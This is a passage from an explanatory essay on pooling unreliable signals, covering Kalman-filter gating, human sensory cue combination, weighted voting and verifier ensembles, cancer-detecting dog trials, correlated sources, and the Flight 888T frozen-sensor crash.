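Many real sensors aren't linear. A radar, for example, measures distance and angle, and converting these to a position requires a nonlinear formula. The usual extensions of the filter approximate that formula with straight lines or a few sample points, which adds an error that the stated variance leaves out. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) points out that this error matters most when the sensor is very good, because it then makes up more of the total error. In some cases the estimate gets worse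 as the sensor gets better. An engineer who buys a more precise radar and enters its new variance may give extra weight to a faulty conversion.

Late readings can cause a similar error. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a radar reading arrives 0.03 seconds after the radar took it. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 0.9 metres in that time, so treating the reading as current misplaces the car by that distance. They recommend keeping a short history of estimates and applying each reading to the estimate for the time the sensor took it.

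### Setting aside surprising readings

Sometimes a sensor fails, as when the rangefinder's beam passes through an open door instead of hitting the end wall. If the rangefinder had read 20 metres instead of 13, a gain of 0.8 would have moved the robot's estimate from 12 metres to 18.4. The usual protection is innovation gating, in which the receiver calculates how far a reading is likely to be from its estimate and discards any reading that falls too far outside that range.

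The expected variance of the surprise is the prediction's variance plus the sensor's, here 4 + 1 = 5, giving a standard deviation of 2.24 metres. A gate that lets through 95% of valid readings extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 4.4 metres, to either side of the prediction, so it accepts the reading of 13 metres and rejects the reading of 20. Gammelli and colleagues describe a gentler response for a car in a storm. When rain makes the camera's readings fail the gate repeatedly, the receiver raises the variance it assigns to the camera and relies more on radar. It restores the camera's weight once the rain clears and the surprises return to their normal size.

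But a gate compares readings with the prediction, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the corridor robot slides 3 metres backwards on a wet floor without registering it. With the settings above, once the gain has settled, the gate extends about 3.2 metres on each side of the prediction. The next reading will probably pass, and if it does, it typically moves the estimate about 1.4 metres towards the true position. If the gate rejects the reading, it widens before the next one.

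Suppose the engineer had been too optimistic about the wheels and had set the movement variance to 0.01 instead of 1. The gate would then be only about 2.1 metres wide, and about five in six of the rangefinder's correct readings would fail it. The few that passed would be those whose errors brought them close to the mistaken prediction, and even these would move the estimate by only about 20 centimetres because the gain is so low. In the system's own data, this would look just like a broken rangefinder. An overconfident receiver can therefore reject the evidence of its mistake and treat each rejection as a sign that the source is unreliable.

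Gating can reduce accuracy even when the filter's model is correct. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) reports 1,200 simulated runs of a filter tracking a target, with every variance set correctly and no faulty readings. The typical position error was 3.28 without a gate and 5.44 with a 95% gate, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. The error was larger with the gate because the filter sometimes discarded valid readings that it needed. The simulation was bound to make gating look bad, since it contained no faults to catch, but it gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost in exchange for protection against them.

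Or also examined filters that adjust their own settings. Engineers often let a filter estimate a sensor's variance from how far recent readings fell from its predictions, but a gate first removes the readings that are furthest off, so the rest make the sensor look better than it is. In the simulation, this tuning produced a variance estimate about 20% too low, which narrowed the gate and reduced the share of readings that passed from 93.6% to 91.0%. The gate's effect on the average is known, so the receiver can correct for it, which brought the estimated variance to within about 4% of the true value. The corrected filter also tracked the target more accurately, but the margins of error overlap.

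Counting the rejections helps detect faults. A 95% gate should reject about one valid reading in twenty, so a long run of rejections means that either the sensor or the prediction has gone wrong. Finding out which takes evidence beyond the count, such as a third sensor.

### How people combine their senses

People often merge measurements, such as when they look at a cup while picking it up. In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people do this by inverse-variance weighting. Four volunteers judged the height of a ridge about 55 millimetres tall, which they saw on a 3D display and felt between finger and thumb through devices that simulated a solid object. The researchers could add visual noise to make the ridge harder to see.

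They first measured each sense alone. People could reliably detect a height difference of about 4.7 millimetres by touch. By sight, they could detect about 2.2 millimetres when the picture was clear and 11 when it was noisiest. The squares of these thresholds are proportional to the variances, so inverse-variance weighting predicts a visual weight of about 82% with the clear picture and 15% with the noisiest.

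To measure the actual weights, Ernst and Banks secretly made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres, and none of the volunteers noticed. If a ridge looks 58 millimetres tall and feels 52, someone who gives vision 82% of the weight should judge it equal to an ordinary ridge of about 57. The volunteers' weights followed the predictions closely, and their judgements with both senses were about as precise as the formula predicted. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have set the weights during the one second that each ridge appeared.

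Later experiments found similar flexibility. According to *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs*, people change the weight they give to touch when a tool makes their hands more or less sensitive to size. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, studied two cues within touch. Someone holding a disk by its edge can judge its size from the distance between the fingers and from how its curve presses into the skin. Optimal weighting of the two cues described people's judgments better than using only the better cue or plain averaging.

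All these experiments concern cues that come from the same object. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* gives the example of a hunter who hears a bird in a tree and sees a branch move. The hunter should combine the sight and the sound if the bird moved the branch, but doing so will spoil the hunter's aim if the wind moved it.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, proposed that people first work out how likely two signals are to have a common cause. In their experiment, 19 students saw a flash and heard a burst of noise at the same moment, each at one of five positions, and reported where both had been. In the model, the probability c of a common cause comes from Bayes' rule, and the estimated position of the sound is

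c × (estimate from both senses) + (1 − c) × (estimate from hearing alone)

The fitted standard deviations were 2.1 degrees for vision and 9.2 degrees for hearing, and the fitted prior probability of a common cause was 28%. That prior was reasonable in this experiment, where the flash and the noise came from the same place only about one time in five, though it seems low for everyday life.

With these values, if someone senses both signals straight ahead, c is about 39%. If they sense the flash 10 degrees to the right and the noise 10 degrees to the left, c falls to about 8%. A rule that always merges the signals would place the noise almost 9 degrees to the right. The model places it about 5 degrees to the left, within a degree or so of where hearing alone would put it. Both placements allow for people's tendency to expect things near the centre. Körding and colleagues' model accounted for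 97% of the variance in the students' responses, compared with 56% for the rule that always merges.

The model also explains an odd finding from an earlier experiment, in which people said on each trial whether the flash and the noise had a single source. When they said there were two sources, they placed the noise too far from the flash. This can happen without the flash pushing the perceived location away, because people tend to perceive two sources on the trials where a hearing error has made the noise seem farther from the flash. Averaging only those trials gives a biased result, as does averaging only the readings that passed a gate.

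Causal inference, like a gate, limits the influence of signals that disagree, but it has no sharp cutoff. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review, reports that the influence of one sense on the other fades gradually as their signals move apart, with partial merging at intermediate distances. Engineers can do something similar by giving a reading less weight the more surprising it is, instead of rejecting it beyond a fixed distance. For the robot on the wet floor, every rangefinder reading would then pull the estimate back a little.

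Human performance isn't as close to optimal as the early results might suggest. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that the nearly optimal results for vision and touch came from experiments in which people saw and felt the object in the same place. Kirsch and Kunde (2019), in *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, had people enclose objects on a screen with cursors they moved by hand. The influence of the hand changed in the direction the theory predicts, but the sizes of the effects consistently differed from its predictions.

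The assumption that the senses are unbiased also fails. *Biases in Visual, Auditory, and Audiovisual Perception of Space* tested 384 participants and found that, on average, people misplace sights and sounds in opposite directions. Someone could therefore weight the two senses perfectly by their variances and still make estimates that are consistently off to one side.

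## Pooling verdicts from several animals or classifiers

About five of APOPO's rats smell each sample, and the laboratory has to combine their responses into one decision. Each rat either pauses or walks on, so the laboratory can't average the responses as it would temperature readings. The simplest method is to count votes, but this wastes information when some voters are much more accurate than others. Probability theory gives the weight each vote should have.

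### How many votes a source deserves

Take a source that is right with probability p, whether or not the target is present. Its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of p ÷ (1 − p), and its "no" has the inverse ratio. If several sources make their errors independently, the receiver multiplies the prior odds by all of their ratios. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition, so each "yes" adds a fixed weight to the logarithm of the odds and each "no" subtracts it. The weight is

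w = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it is the best way to combine independent votes from sources of known accuracy. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

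One source with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, slightly more than the combined 2.03 of five sources with 60% accuracy. If the better source's verdict is "yes" and the other five verdicts are "no", even prior odds become 9 ÷ 1.5^5, or 1.19, which is a 54% probability that "yes" is correct. A sixth "no" from a source with 60% accuracy would reverse the overall verdict.

The crude sources are still no substitute for the good one. Five of them all agree in only about 9% of cases, and a majority vote needs about 40 of them to match the good one's 90% accuracy. Giving all six sources in the example an equal vote, with the good one breaking ties, would lower accuracy from 90% to about 86%.

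With the correct weights, the five crude sources change the probability of a target but never which answer is more likely. If the good source's verdict is "no", the probability of a target is 10%. If the verdicts of four of the five crude sources are then "yes", it rises to 27%. A receiver that acts when the probability is at least 20% should therefore act despite the good source's "no".

When there are two possible answers, a source that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, which makes one with 30% accuracy as useful as one with 70%, as Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*. With more than two possible answers, a source can be wrong more often than right and still get a positive weight. A formula in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on pooling language models' answers, implies a weight of log((K − 1) × p ÷ (1 − p)) for a source with accuracy p on a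 question with K possible answers, if its errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. On a four-way question, a source that is right 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.69. The paper also proves that a plain majority vote is optimal when all the sources are equally accurate.

Many narrow sources recognise targets better than non-targets, or the reverse, so each needs two weights, one for an alert and one for silence. Each weight is the logarithm of that outcome's likelihood ratio. In the comparison with Xpert, an alert from the rats would add 1.25 and their silence would subtract 4.02.

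*Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes that the weights are optimal only when they are calculated from the sources' true accuracies. A receiver usually has only estimates. If it took a record of ten correct answers out of ten at face value, it would give that source infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich found that no rule for using estimated accuracies is optimal unless the receiver starts with some prior belief about the true ones. Li starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, which makes the weight log((hits + 1) ÷ (misses + 1)). A source with ten correct answers out of ten then has a weight of 2.40, and an untested source has a weight of zero.

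### Averaging probabilities or adding evidence

Some classifiers report a probability instead of a verdict. The linear opinion pool takes a weighted average of these probabilities, and the logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of the logarithms of their odds. In both, the weights add up to 1, so the pooled probability lies between the lowest and highest reports.

Neither average is right when the reports rest on independent evidence, because two independent reasons to believe something are stronger than either one. The receiver should then combine the likelihood ratios:

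pooled odds = prior odds × (first odds ÷ prior odds) × (second odds ÷ prior odds)

Dividing by the prior odds removes the base rate that each classifier has already included, so that it counts only once. The three methods can give very different results. With a prior of 50% and equal weights:

| Reports | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
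| 99% and 50% | 75% | 91% | 99% |
| 99% and 0.01% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

In the second row, one classifier has no information and reports the base rate. Adding evidence keeps the other classifier's 99% unchanged, while the linear pool lowers it to 75%. In the third row, one extreme report dominates the result of every method except the linear pool. A report of exactly 0% would force the logarithmic pool to 0% whatever the other sources reported, which is dangerous if the 0% came from a software fault. Li avoids this by keeping every probability between 0.1% and 99.9%.

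The linear pool suits a receiver who thinks one source is right for the case but doesn't know which. Suppose a wildlife camera has one classifier for summer photographs and another for winter, and an undated photograph is equally likely to come from either season. The correct probability is then the plain average of the two outputs.

The logarithmic pool is better for sources that have analysed the same evidence in different ways. It also gives the same answer whether the receiver pools the reports before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two sources report 90% and 10%, and the receiver then gets an independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 9. The logarithmic pool gives 90% in either order. The linear pool gives 90% if the receiver pools first, but if it updates each report first, the reports become 99% and 50%, which average to about 74%.

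When sources share part of their evidence, as they often do, the receiver can let the logarithmic weights add up to more than 1 but less than the number of sources, and choose the total that works best on cases with known answers. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that a linear pool (a weighted average) of well-calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is itself badly calibrated, with probabilities that are too cautious, or too close to the middle.

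### Cooke's test for experts

The pools don't specify how much weight each source should get. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed basing each expert's weight on how well they do on test questions. Experts estimate quantities, such as the failure rate of a valve, by giving a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low. Some of the questions are "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst already knows.

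For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as the expert being scored did. A second score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight in a linear pool is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

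The calibration score falls steeply as an expert's counts move away from the expected ones. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores about 0.97. An overconfident expert with 5 answers in each group scores about 0.00014, roughly 7,000 times lower. Scores for narrowness usually differ by much less, so an expert whose ranges often miss the true answer can't make up for it by keeping them narrow.

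Robert Clemen questioned in 2008 whether these weights still beat equal ones on questions that hadn't been used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with an analysis of 33 studies, and the weights beat equal ones in most of them. The method suits forecasting programs and sensors that report a range, if the receiver has a dozen or more seed questions similar to the real ones. It can't score a rat's pause, because a pause doesn't give a range.

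### Estimating reliability without the answers

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each source's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the sources, even when nobody knows the correct answer for any case. Their example used anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients.

The reasoning is easiest with three sources that make independent errors. Let q = 2p − 1, so that q is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, which leads to

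2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = q₁ × q₂

Three sources form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products of their q values are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the first source's q, which is 0.64. Its q is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy 90%. The same method gives accuracies of 80% and 70% for the other two sources, and the receiver does not need to see any correct answers to use it.

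Dawid and Skene's full method works for any number of sources and estimates separate error rates for each kind of case. It starts with the majority verdict on every case. It then estimates each source's error rates as if the current verdicts were true, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each verdict, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

Unlike Roxanne, who certifies her fuel gauge by its own readings, the receiver relies on an assumption from outside the data, that the sources err independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the receiver will mistake their agreement for accuracy. The receiver must also assume that most of the sources are better than chance, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same rates of agreement as accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

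AI developers face a similar problem when they let a model answer a question many times and must then pick the best attempt. Often at least one attempt is right, but the developers don't know which. Programs called verifiers can score the attempts, though each is unreliable. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used 33 verifiers to judge answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some verifiers were language models acting as judges, and others were reward models, which are classifiers that output only a score.

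The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so weights fitted to the correct answers beat a plain average of the scores by as much as 11.2 points. With correct answers for only 1% of the questions, however, accuracy dropped by about 20% on average.

Their system, Weaver, works around this by estimating reliability from agreement. It turns every score into a yes or a no, discards the weakest verifiers, and finds the error rates that best explain how often each pair agrees. It needs correct answers to perhaps five or ten questions, mainly to estimate how often the model is right. The answers it selected were right 87.7% of the time on average, about the same as o3-mini, a stronger model at the time, for which the paper reports both 86.7% and 88.2%. The team then trained one small model to imitate the pooled score. This model kept almost all of the accuracy and cut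 the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

Li's results seem to conflict with Weaver's practice of discarding weak verifiers. Li pooled between 38 and 174 AI judges on each of four benchmarks, where the judges chose the better of two answers. On all four benchmarks, keeping every judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. One reason is that disagreement from weak judges helps identify the difficult cases. The gain was small in absolute terms. In the most favourable comparison, the typical probability assigned to the correct answer rose from 98.7% to 99.4%.

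But Li had correct answers for half of the cases and used them to weight the judges and correct the pooled probabilities. Without that final correction, dropping weak judges sometimes improved the result. A weak source is useful if the receiver can learn its faults, but Weaver has too few correct answers to learn them directly.

### Learning the weights as results come in

The methods so far assume that a source's reliability stays the same. Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, doesn't need this assumption. Every source starts with an equal weight. For each case, the receiver picks one source at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. Once the truth is known, the receiver multiplies the weight of every source that was wrong by

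e^(−η)

where η is a small positive number that sets how fast the weights change. With N sources, T cases and a suitable η, the expected number of mistakes is at most

mistakes of the best source + √(T × ln N ÷ 2)

For 10 sources and 1,000 cases, the second term is 34. The matching η is 0.136, so each mistake reduces a source's weight by about 13%. Over 100,000 cases, the second term is 339, or about a third of a percent of the cases. The guarantee holds even if the sources share their errors or an opponent chose the cases in advance.

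Hedge requires the receiver to learn the truth in every case, including those where the sources were silent. Its guarantee also only compares it with the best single source, which may be a low standard. A majority vote of five independent sources that are each 80% accurate is right 94% of the time, whereas Hedge's guarantee for the same five is slightly below 80%. One remedy is to add the majority vote as an extra source. Hedge will then do nearly as well as the vote if the vote turns out best, and in the example with 10 sources, the second term rises only from 34 to 35. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), which is about learning over time how to combine experts, treats the log-odds weights as the ideal for yes-or-no questions.

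Hedge suits a stream of cases with quick feedback, such as spam filtering. It is a poor fit for cancer screening, where the correct answer may not be known for years and most people with a negative result never have a biopsy.

### SpotitEarly's Labradors

Two companies have tested systems that pool several dogs' verdicts on human breath. *Non-invasive multiple cancer screening using trained detection canines and artificial intelligence* (Half, Ovcharenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the Israeli company SpotitEarly's system with 1,386 people. Of these, 261 had breast, lung, colorectal or prostate cancer, which the dogs had learned to recognise. Another 77 had other cancers, and 1,048 had no cancer.

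Each person breathed into a surgical mask for five minutes. Labradors then smelled the masks in sets of six, with at most two from cancer patients, and sat down beside any that smelled of cancer. Software combined the sits with each dog's body language, recorded by cameras and sensors, to produce a verdict for that dog. The result was the majority verdict of four dogs, with a fifth to break ties. The system found 245 of the 261 cancers and gave 60 false alarms among the 1,048 people without cancer, according to Science News' *Dogs team up with AI to sniff out cancer*.

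Half and colleagues also worked out how a single dog would have done if only its sits had counted. The two middle rows below show what pooling could achieve with plain sits from dogs that make independent errors:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One dog sits (reported) | 64.4% | 93.9% |
| At least two of four dogs sit (calculated) | 87% | 98% |
| Majority of four, with a fifth for ties (calculated) | 76% | 99.8% |
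| Full system (reported) | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The paper attributes the difference between the first and last rows to AI and reports that performance "decreased dramatically" without it. But the first row has one dog without software and the last has four or five dogs with it, so pooling alone could have produced much of the gain.

The table also shows why a majority isn't always the right rule. A sit has a likelihood ratio of 10.6 and adds a weight of 2.36, while not sitting subtracts only 0.97, so one sit outweighs two dogs that walk on. If two of four dogs sat, the probability of cancer in this trial would be about 80%. If a fifth dog walked on, the probability would still be 60%, yet the sample would be classed as clear under the majority rule.

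Neither calculated rule reaches 93.9% sensitivity, so the software must have contributed something, though perhaps less than it appears. A majority vote of five independent verdicts, each with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, would give about 94% for both, almost exactly the reported result. Such a verdict separates cancer from its absence no better than a plain sit does (its d′ is about 1.7, against 1.9 for a sit), but its criterion is lower. The software could therefore have simply made each dog's verdict positive more readily, leaving the vote to remove the extra false alarms.

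If the dogs tended to make the same mistakes, the vote would have removed fewer of them and the software must have done more. There is a hint of this in a repeatability check. When samples from 305 people went through the system twice, the results matched 95.1% of the time. Random errors would have given about 88%, so the system seems to have repeated many of its mistakes on the same samples.

The analysis left out people with benign tumours. In the KDOG trial, dogs had halted on benign tumours about as often as on cancers, so the 94.3% specificity may be higher than a clinic that sees such patients would get. SpotitEarly has a commercial interest in the result, and its chief technology officer, Assaf Rabinowicz, co-wrote the paper. After the trial, the company built a new algorithm that weights the dogs' verdicts and adds the person's age, sex and medical history. In a simulation, it reached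 94.8% sensitivity and 96.2% specificity.

### Dognosis in Karnataka

Dognosis, the Bengaluru start-up that films dogs as they sniff, included patient data from the outset in a larger trial at six hospitals in Karnataka, India. The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* published the results in April 2026 as *Canine Olfaction Combined With Bayesian Modeling for Multicancer Detection From Breath Samples*. The researchers fitted their statistical model to samples from 1,773 people and tested it on samples from another 1,502. The test group had 283 people with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 1,219 controls, who were healthy volunteers, people with other chronic diseases, or people with a benign biopsy.

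*Can dogs help detect cancer?* (Rai, 2026) reports that at least three of seven dogs smelled each sample. The model then combined their responses using each dog's track record and the participant's background, including age, sex and tobacco use. This is the kind of Bayesian pooling described above, with the patient data helping to set the prior.

The system found 257 of the 283 cancers and gave 106 false positives among the 1,219 controls, according to The Medical Republic's *Pairing man's best friend with statistical modelling to sniff out cancer*. (One sentence in the article swaps the two group sizes, but the later counts are correct.) The sensitivity was 90.8% and the false-positive rate 8.7%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 10.4.

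In the trial, 257 of the 363 people with a positive result had cancer, or 71%. That figure depends on how the researchers recruited participants, with about one cancer patient for every four controls. If 1% of the people screened had cancer, a positive result would raise the probability to only about 9.5%. Among 100,000 people, the system would find about 908 of 1,000 cancers and raise about 8,600 false alarms. A negative result would lower the probability from 1% to about 0.1%.

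The model's result already reflects the patient's age and smoking. A doctor who starts from a higher prior probability because the patient is an elderly smoker, and then multiplies the odds by 10.4, counts those facts twice.

Dog with Blog's *Can Dogs Smell Cancer?* gives an AUC of 0.832 for the patients' risk factors alone, 0.932 for the dogs alone and 0.962 for both together. The published abstract confirms the last figure. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, two independent sources with the first two AUCs should also reach 0.962 when combined. The dogs therefore seem to have detected something other than age or tobacco, since otherwise adding the risk factors would have helped less.

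The weights for individual dogs probably mattered little. Awesome Capital's *Dognosis publishes Phase-2 Trial in Journal of Clinical Oncology* (2026) reports that differences between dogs accounted for less than 2% of the variation in their responses. When sources are that similar, equal weights are close to optimal. According to Dog with Blog, the result also held when the researchers removed one dog from the pool.

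The biggest reservation is that this was a case-control study, in which researchers assemble people they know to have cancer and people they believe not to. Such studies tend to overstate a test's accuracy. That may be why risk factors alone, without any dogs, reached 0.832. They separated the two groups fairly well, perhaps because the patients were older or used more tobacco than the controls. Among people of similar age who come for screening, risk factors would be less good at identifying who has cancer, and the combined system would lose some of its accuracy. The abstract also doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate for the controls with benign biopsies.

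Dognosis paid for the study, and seven of the authors had financial ties to the company. In an editorial in the same journal, Shiran Shapira and Nadir Arber called the results striking but left open whether dogs could meet the standards for screening whole populations. "Dogs may smell cancer; but they cannot screen the world," they wrote. They thought the findings might be most valuable for identifying the chemicals dogs detect, so that engineers could build electronic noses. Arber is also the senior author of the SpotitEarly trial, although Dog with Blog presents him and Shapira as experts with no stake in the work.

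Dognosis plans another study, FirstAlert, of apparently healthy people at higher risk of cancer. It will recruit people before anyone knows who has the disease, so it should give a better estimate of how many false alarms a screening programme would produce.

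## Checking that the signals are independent and uncontaminated

Pooling sources by multiplying likelihood ratios or adding precisions is correct only when every signal brings new evidence. Otherwise the receiver counts some of the evidence twice and becomes overconfident, even though the calculation looks the same as usual. This can happen when sources share a fault, like thermometers hanging on the same sunny wall. It can also happen when a source picks up the receiver's expectation, as when a dog reacts to its handler's suspicion. Or a report may already contain the receiver's prior, as when a specialist starts from the referring doctor's guess.

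### What ten similar sources are worth

Suppose ten thermometers hang on that wall, and each has an error variance of 4. Half of the variance comes from the sun, which affects all ten equally, and half comes from each thermometer's own faults. Averaging the ten readings reduces the variance from the faults from 2 to 0.2, but the variance from the sun stays at 2, for a total of 2.2. Since 4 ÷ 2.2 is about 1.8, the average is only as accurate as one from about 1.8 thermometers with independent errors.

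The error correlation ρ is the degree to which sources go wrong on the same cases. Here it is the sun's share of the variance, 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. For n equally good sources with the same correlation between every pair,

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The idea of an equivalent number of independent sources comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. The formula gives:

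| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

Two sources with a correlation of 0.1 are worth as much as ten with a correlation of 0.5. As *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) points out, the value of a large group approaches a ceiling of 1 ÷ ρ independent sources, where ρ is the correlation between its members. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe the contribution of one more correlated expert as usually very small. If ten thermometers hang on the same sunny wall, the money for an eleventh would be better spent on shading the wall, which reduces the error they share.

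A similar rule applies to probabilities. *Tell Me Why* (2025), a paper on paying experts to explain their forecasts, shows that when the evidence follows bell curves, the receiver should add up the log likelihood ratios and divide by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Suppose ten classifiers each report evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 for a target whose prior is 1%. If their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 3^10, or about 59,000, and the probability rises to 99.8%. If their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, the combined ratio is about 7.4 and the probability rises to only 7%.

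Correlation also changes the best weights for sources of unequal quality. In the earlier example, the thermometers had standard deviations of 1 and 2 degrees and independent errors, and the best weight for the crude one was 0.2. If the receiver keeps that weight, the merged reading becomes worse than the good thermometer alone once ρ exceeds about 0.31. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the crude thermometer is zero. At 0.8 it is minus one third, because the crude thermometer exaggerates the error the two share. If it reads higher than the good one, the good one is probably too high as well. But a negative weight is risky. If the errors were in fact independent, a weight of minus one third would give a variance of 2.2, compared with 1 for the good thermometer alone, so a receiver who is unsure of the correlation should ignore the crude thermometer.

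Correlated sources can also be unanimously wrong far more often than the receiver expects. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations with panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong together on about one in 20 million questions. This rises to about one in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2, and one in 66 with a correlation of 0.5. These correlations are between the advisers' underlying tendencies to err, and their actual errors are somewhat less correlated. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that human experts' errors were modestly dependent and that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

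### Merging without knowing the correlation

Often the receiver suspects that two estimates overlap but cannot say by how much. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, is a way to merge them safely. If the estimates are a and b, with variances A and B, the receiver chooses a number w between 0 and 1 and calculates

1 ÷ V = w ÷ A + (1 − w) ÷ B

merged estimate = V × (w × a ÷ A + (1 − w) × b ÷ B)

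Ordinary merging adds the two sources' precisions. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them, so the merged precision is never higher than the better source's.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the simplest case as an example, with two readings that each have a variance of 1. Ordinary merging gives a variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1. The true variance of their average is (1 + ρ) ÷ 2, where ρ is their correlation, so it lies between 0 and 1. A stated variance of 1 may therefore be too cautious but never overconfident.

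Covariance intersection is no better than using the more accurate source when estimating a single quantity, but it helps when each source is good at a different part of the problem. Suppose one radar station locates a ship with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and a second station has the reverse. Weighting the stations equally gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. That is much better overall than either station alone, though it is twice the 0.9 that the receiver could claim if the errors were independent.

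The guarantee holds for any correlation, but *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* specifies that neither source may understate its own variance. A thermometer whose label understates its variance would still mislead the receiver. The method is also pessimistic because, according to *State Estimation* (2026), it treats the sources as totally correlated and can't use any independent information they contain. A receiver with enough past cases to estimate ρ can usually do better by using that estimate.

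### Two frozen sensors on Flight 888T

Aircraft carry spare sensors so that the computers can discard one that disagrees with the others. This works well if sensors fail separately. Suppose each of three sensors fails once in 100,000 flights. If the failures are independent, two will fail on the same flight about once in three billion flights. That figure doesn't apply if something can damage two sensors at once.

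On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operating as XL Airways Germany Flight 888T crashed into the sea off the south of France, killing all seven people on board. BEA, the French accident investigator, describes the flight as a check of the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting its three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall, so the A320's computers normally limit it.

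Water got into at least two of the sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigation. The water froze at about 32,000 feet, and sensors 1 and 2 stuck at almost the same angle, about 4 degrees. That angle was normal for cruising, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

The voting logic made this worse by discarding the only sensor that was right. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from a German investigation of a later incident on the closely related A321, explains how the logic works. The computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject one that is too far from it. As long as sensors 1 and 2 pass, the computers use only those two. If sensor 3 had correctly read 15 degrees on Flight 888T, for example, the average would have been 7.7 degrees. The two frozen sensors would have been within 4 degrees of that average, and the working sensor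 more than 7 degrees away.

The crew then decided to test the stall protection by slowing down until it activated. They tried this at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual called for 14,000. The protection never activated, because sensors 1 and 2 still indicated an angle of about 4 degrees. Sensor 3 did set off a separate stall warning, but the crew lost control while trying to recover, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute later.

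The investigators, whose findings Albright (2016) reproduces, mention two other clues. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The results differed, which triggered a message to check the weight, but nobody noticed it. The crew's programme of checks also listed the speeds at which the protection should act, but the crew didn't compare these with their actual speed. Both clues depended on something other than the angle-of-attack sensors, so the ice couldn't corrupt them in the same way. The investigators also blamed several other factors, including the low altitude and the crew's lack of training for such flights.

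In the 2014 incident that BFU investigated, two sensors froze on an A321 with 109 people on board. This time the stuck angle was high enough to activate the protection, which pushed the nose down until the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The computers again rejected the working sensor, and the fault message listed it as faulty. On the technicians' advice, the crew first switched off the unit connected to that sensor, which changed nothing. The technicians then looked at all three readings and suggested the other two sensors might be frozen. Switching off one of those sensors' units restored normal handling, and the aircraft landed safely.

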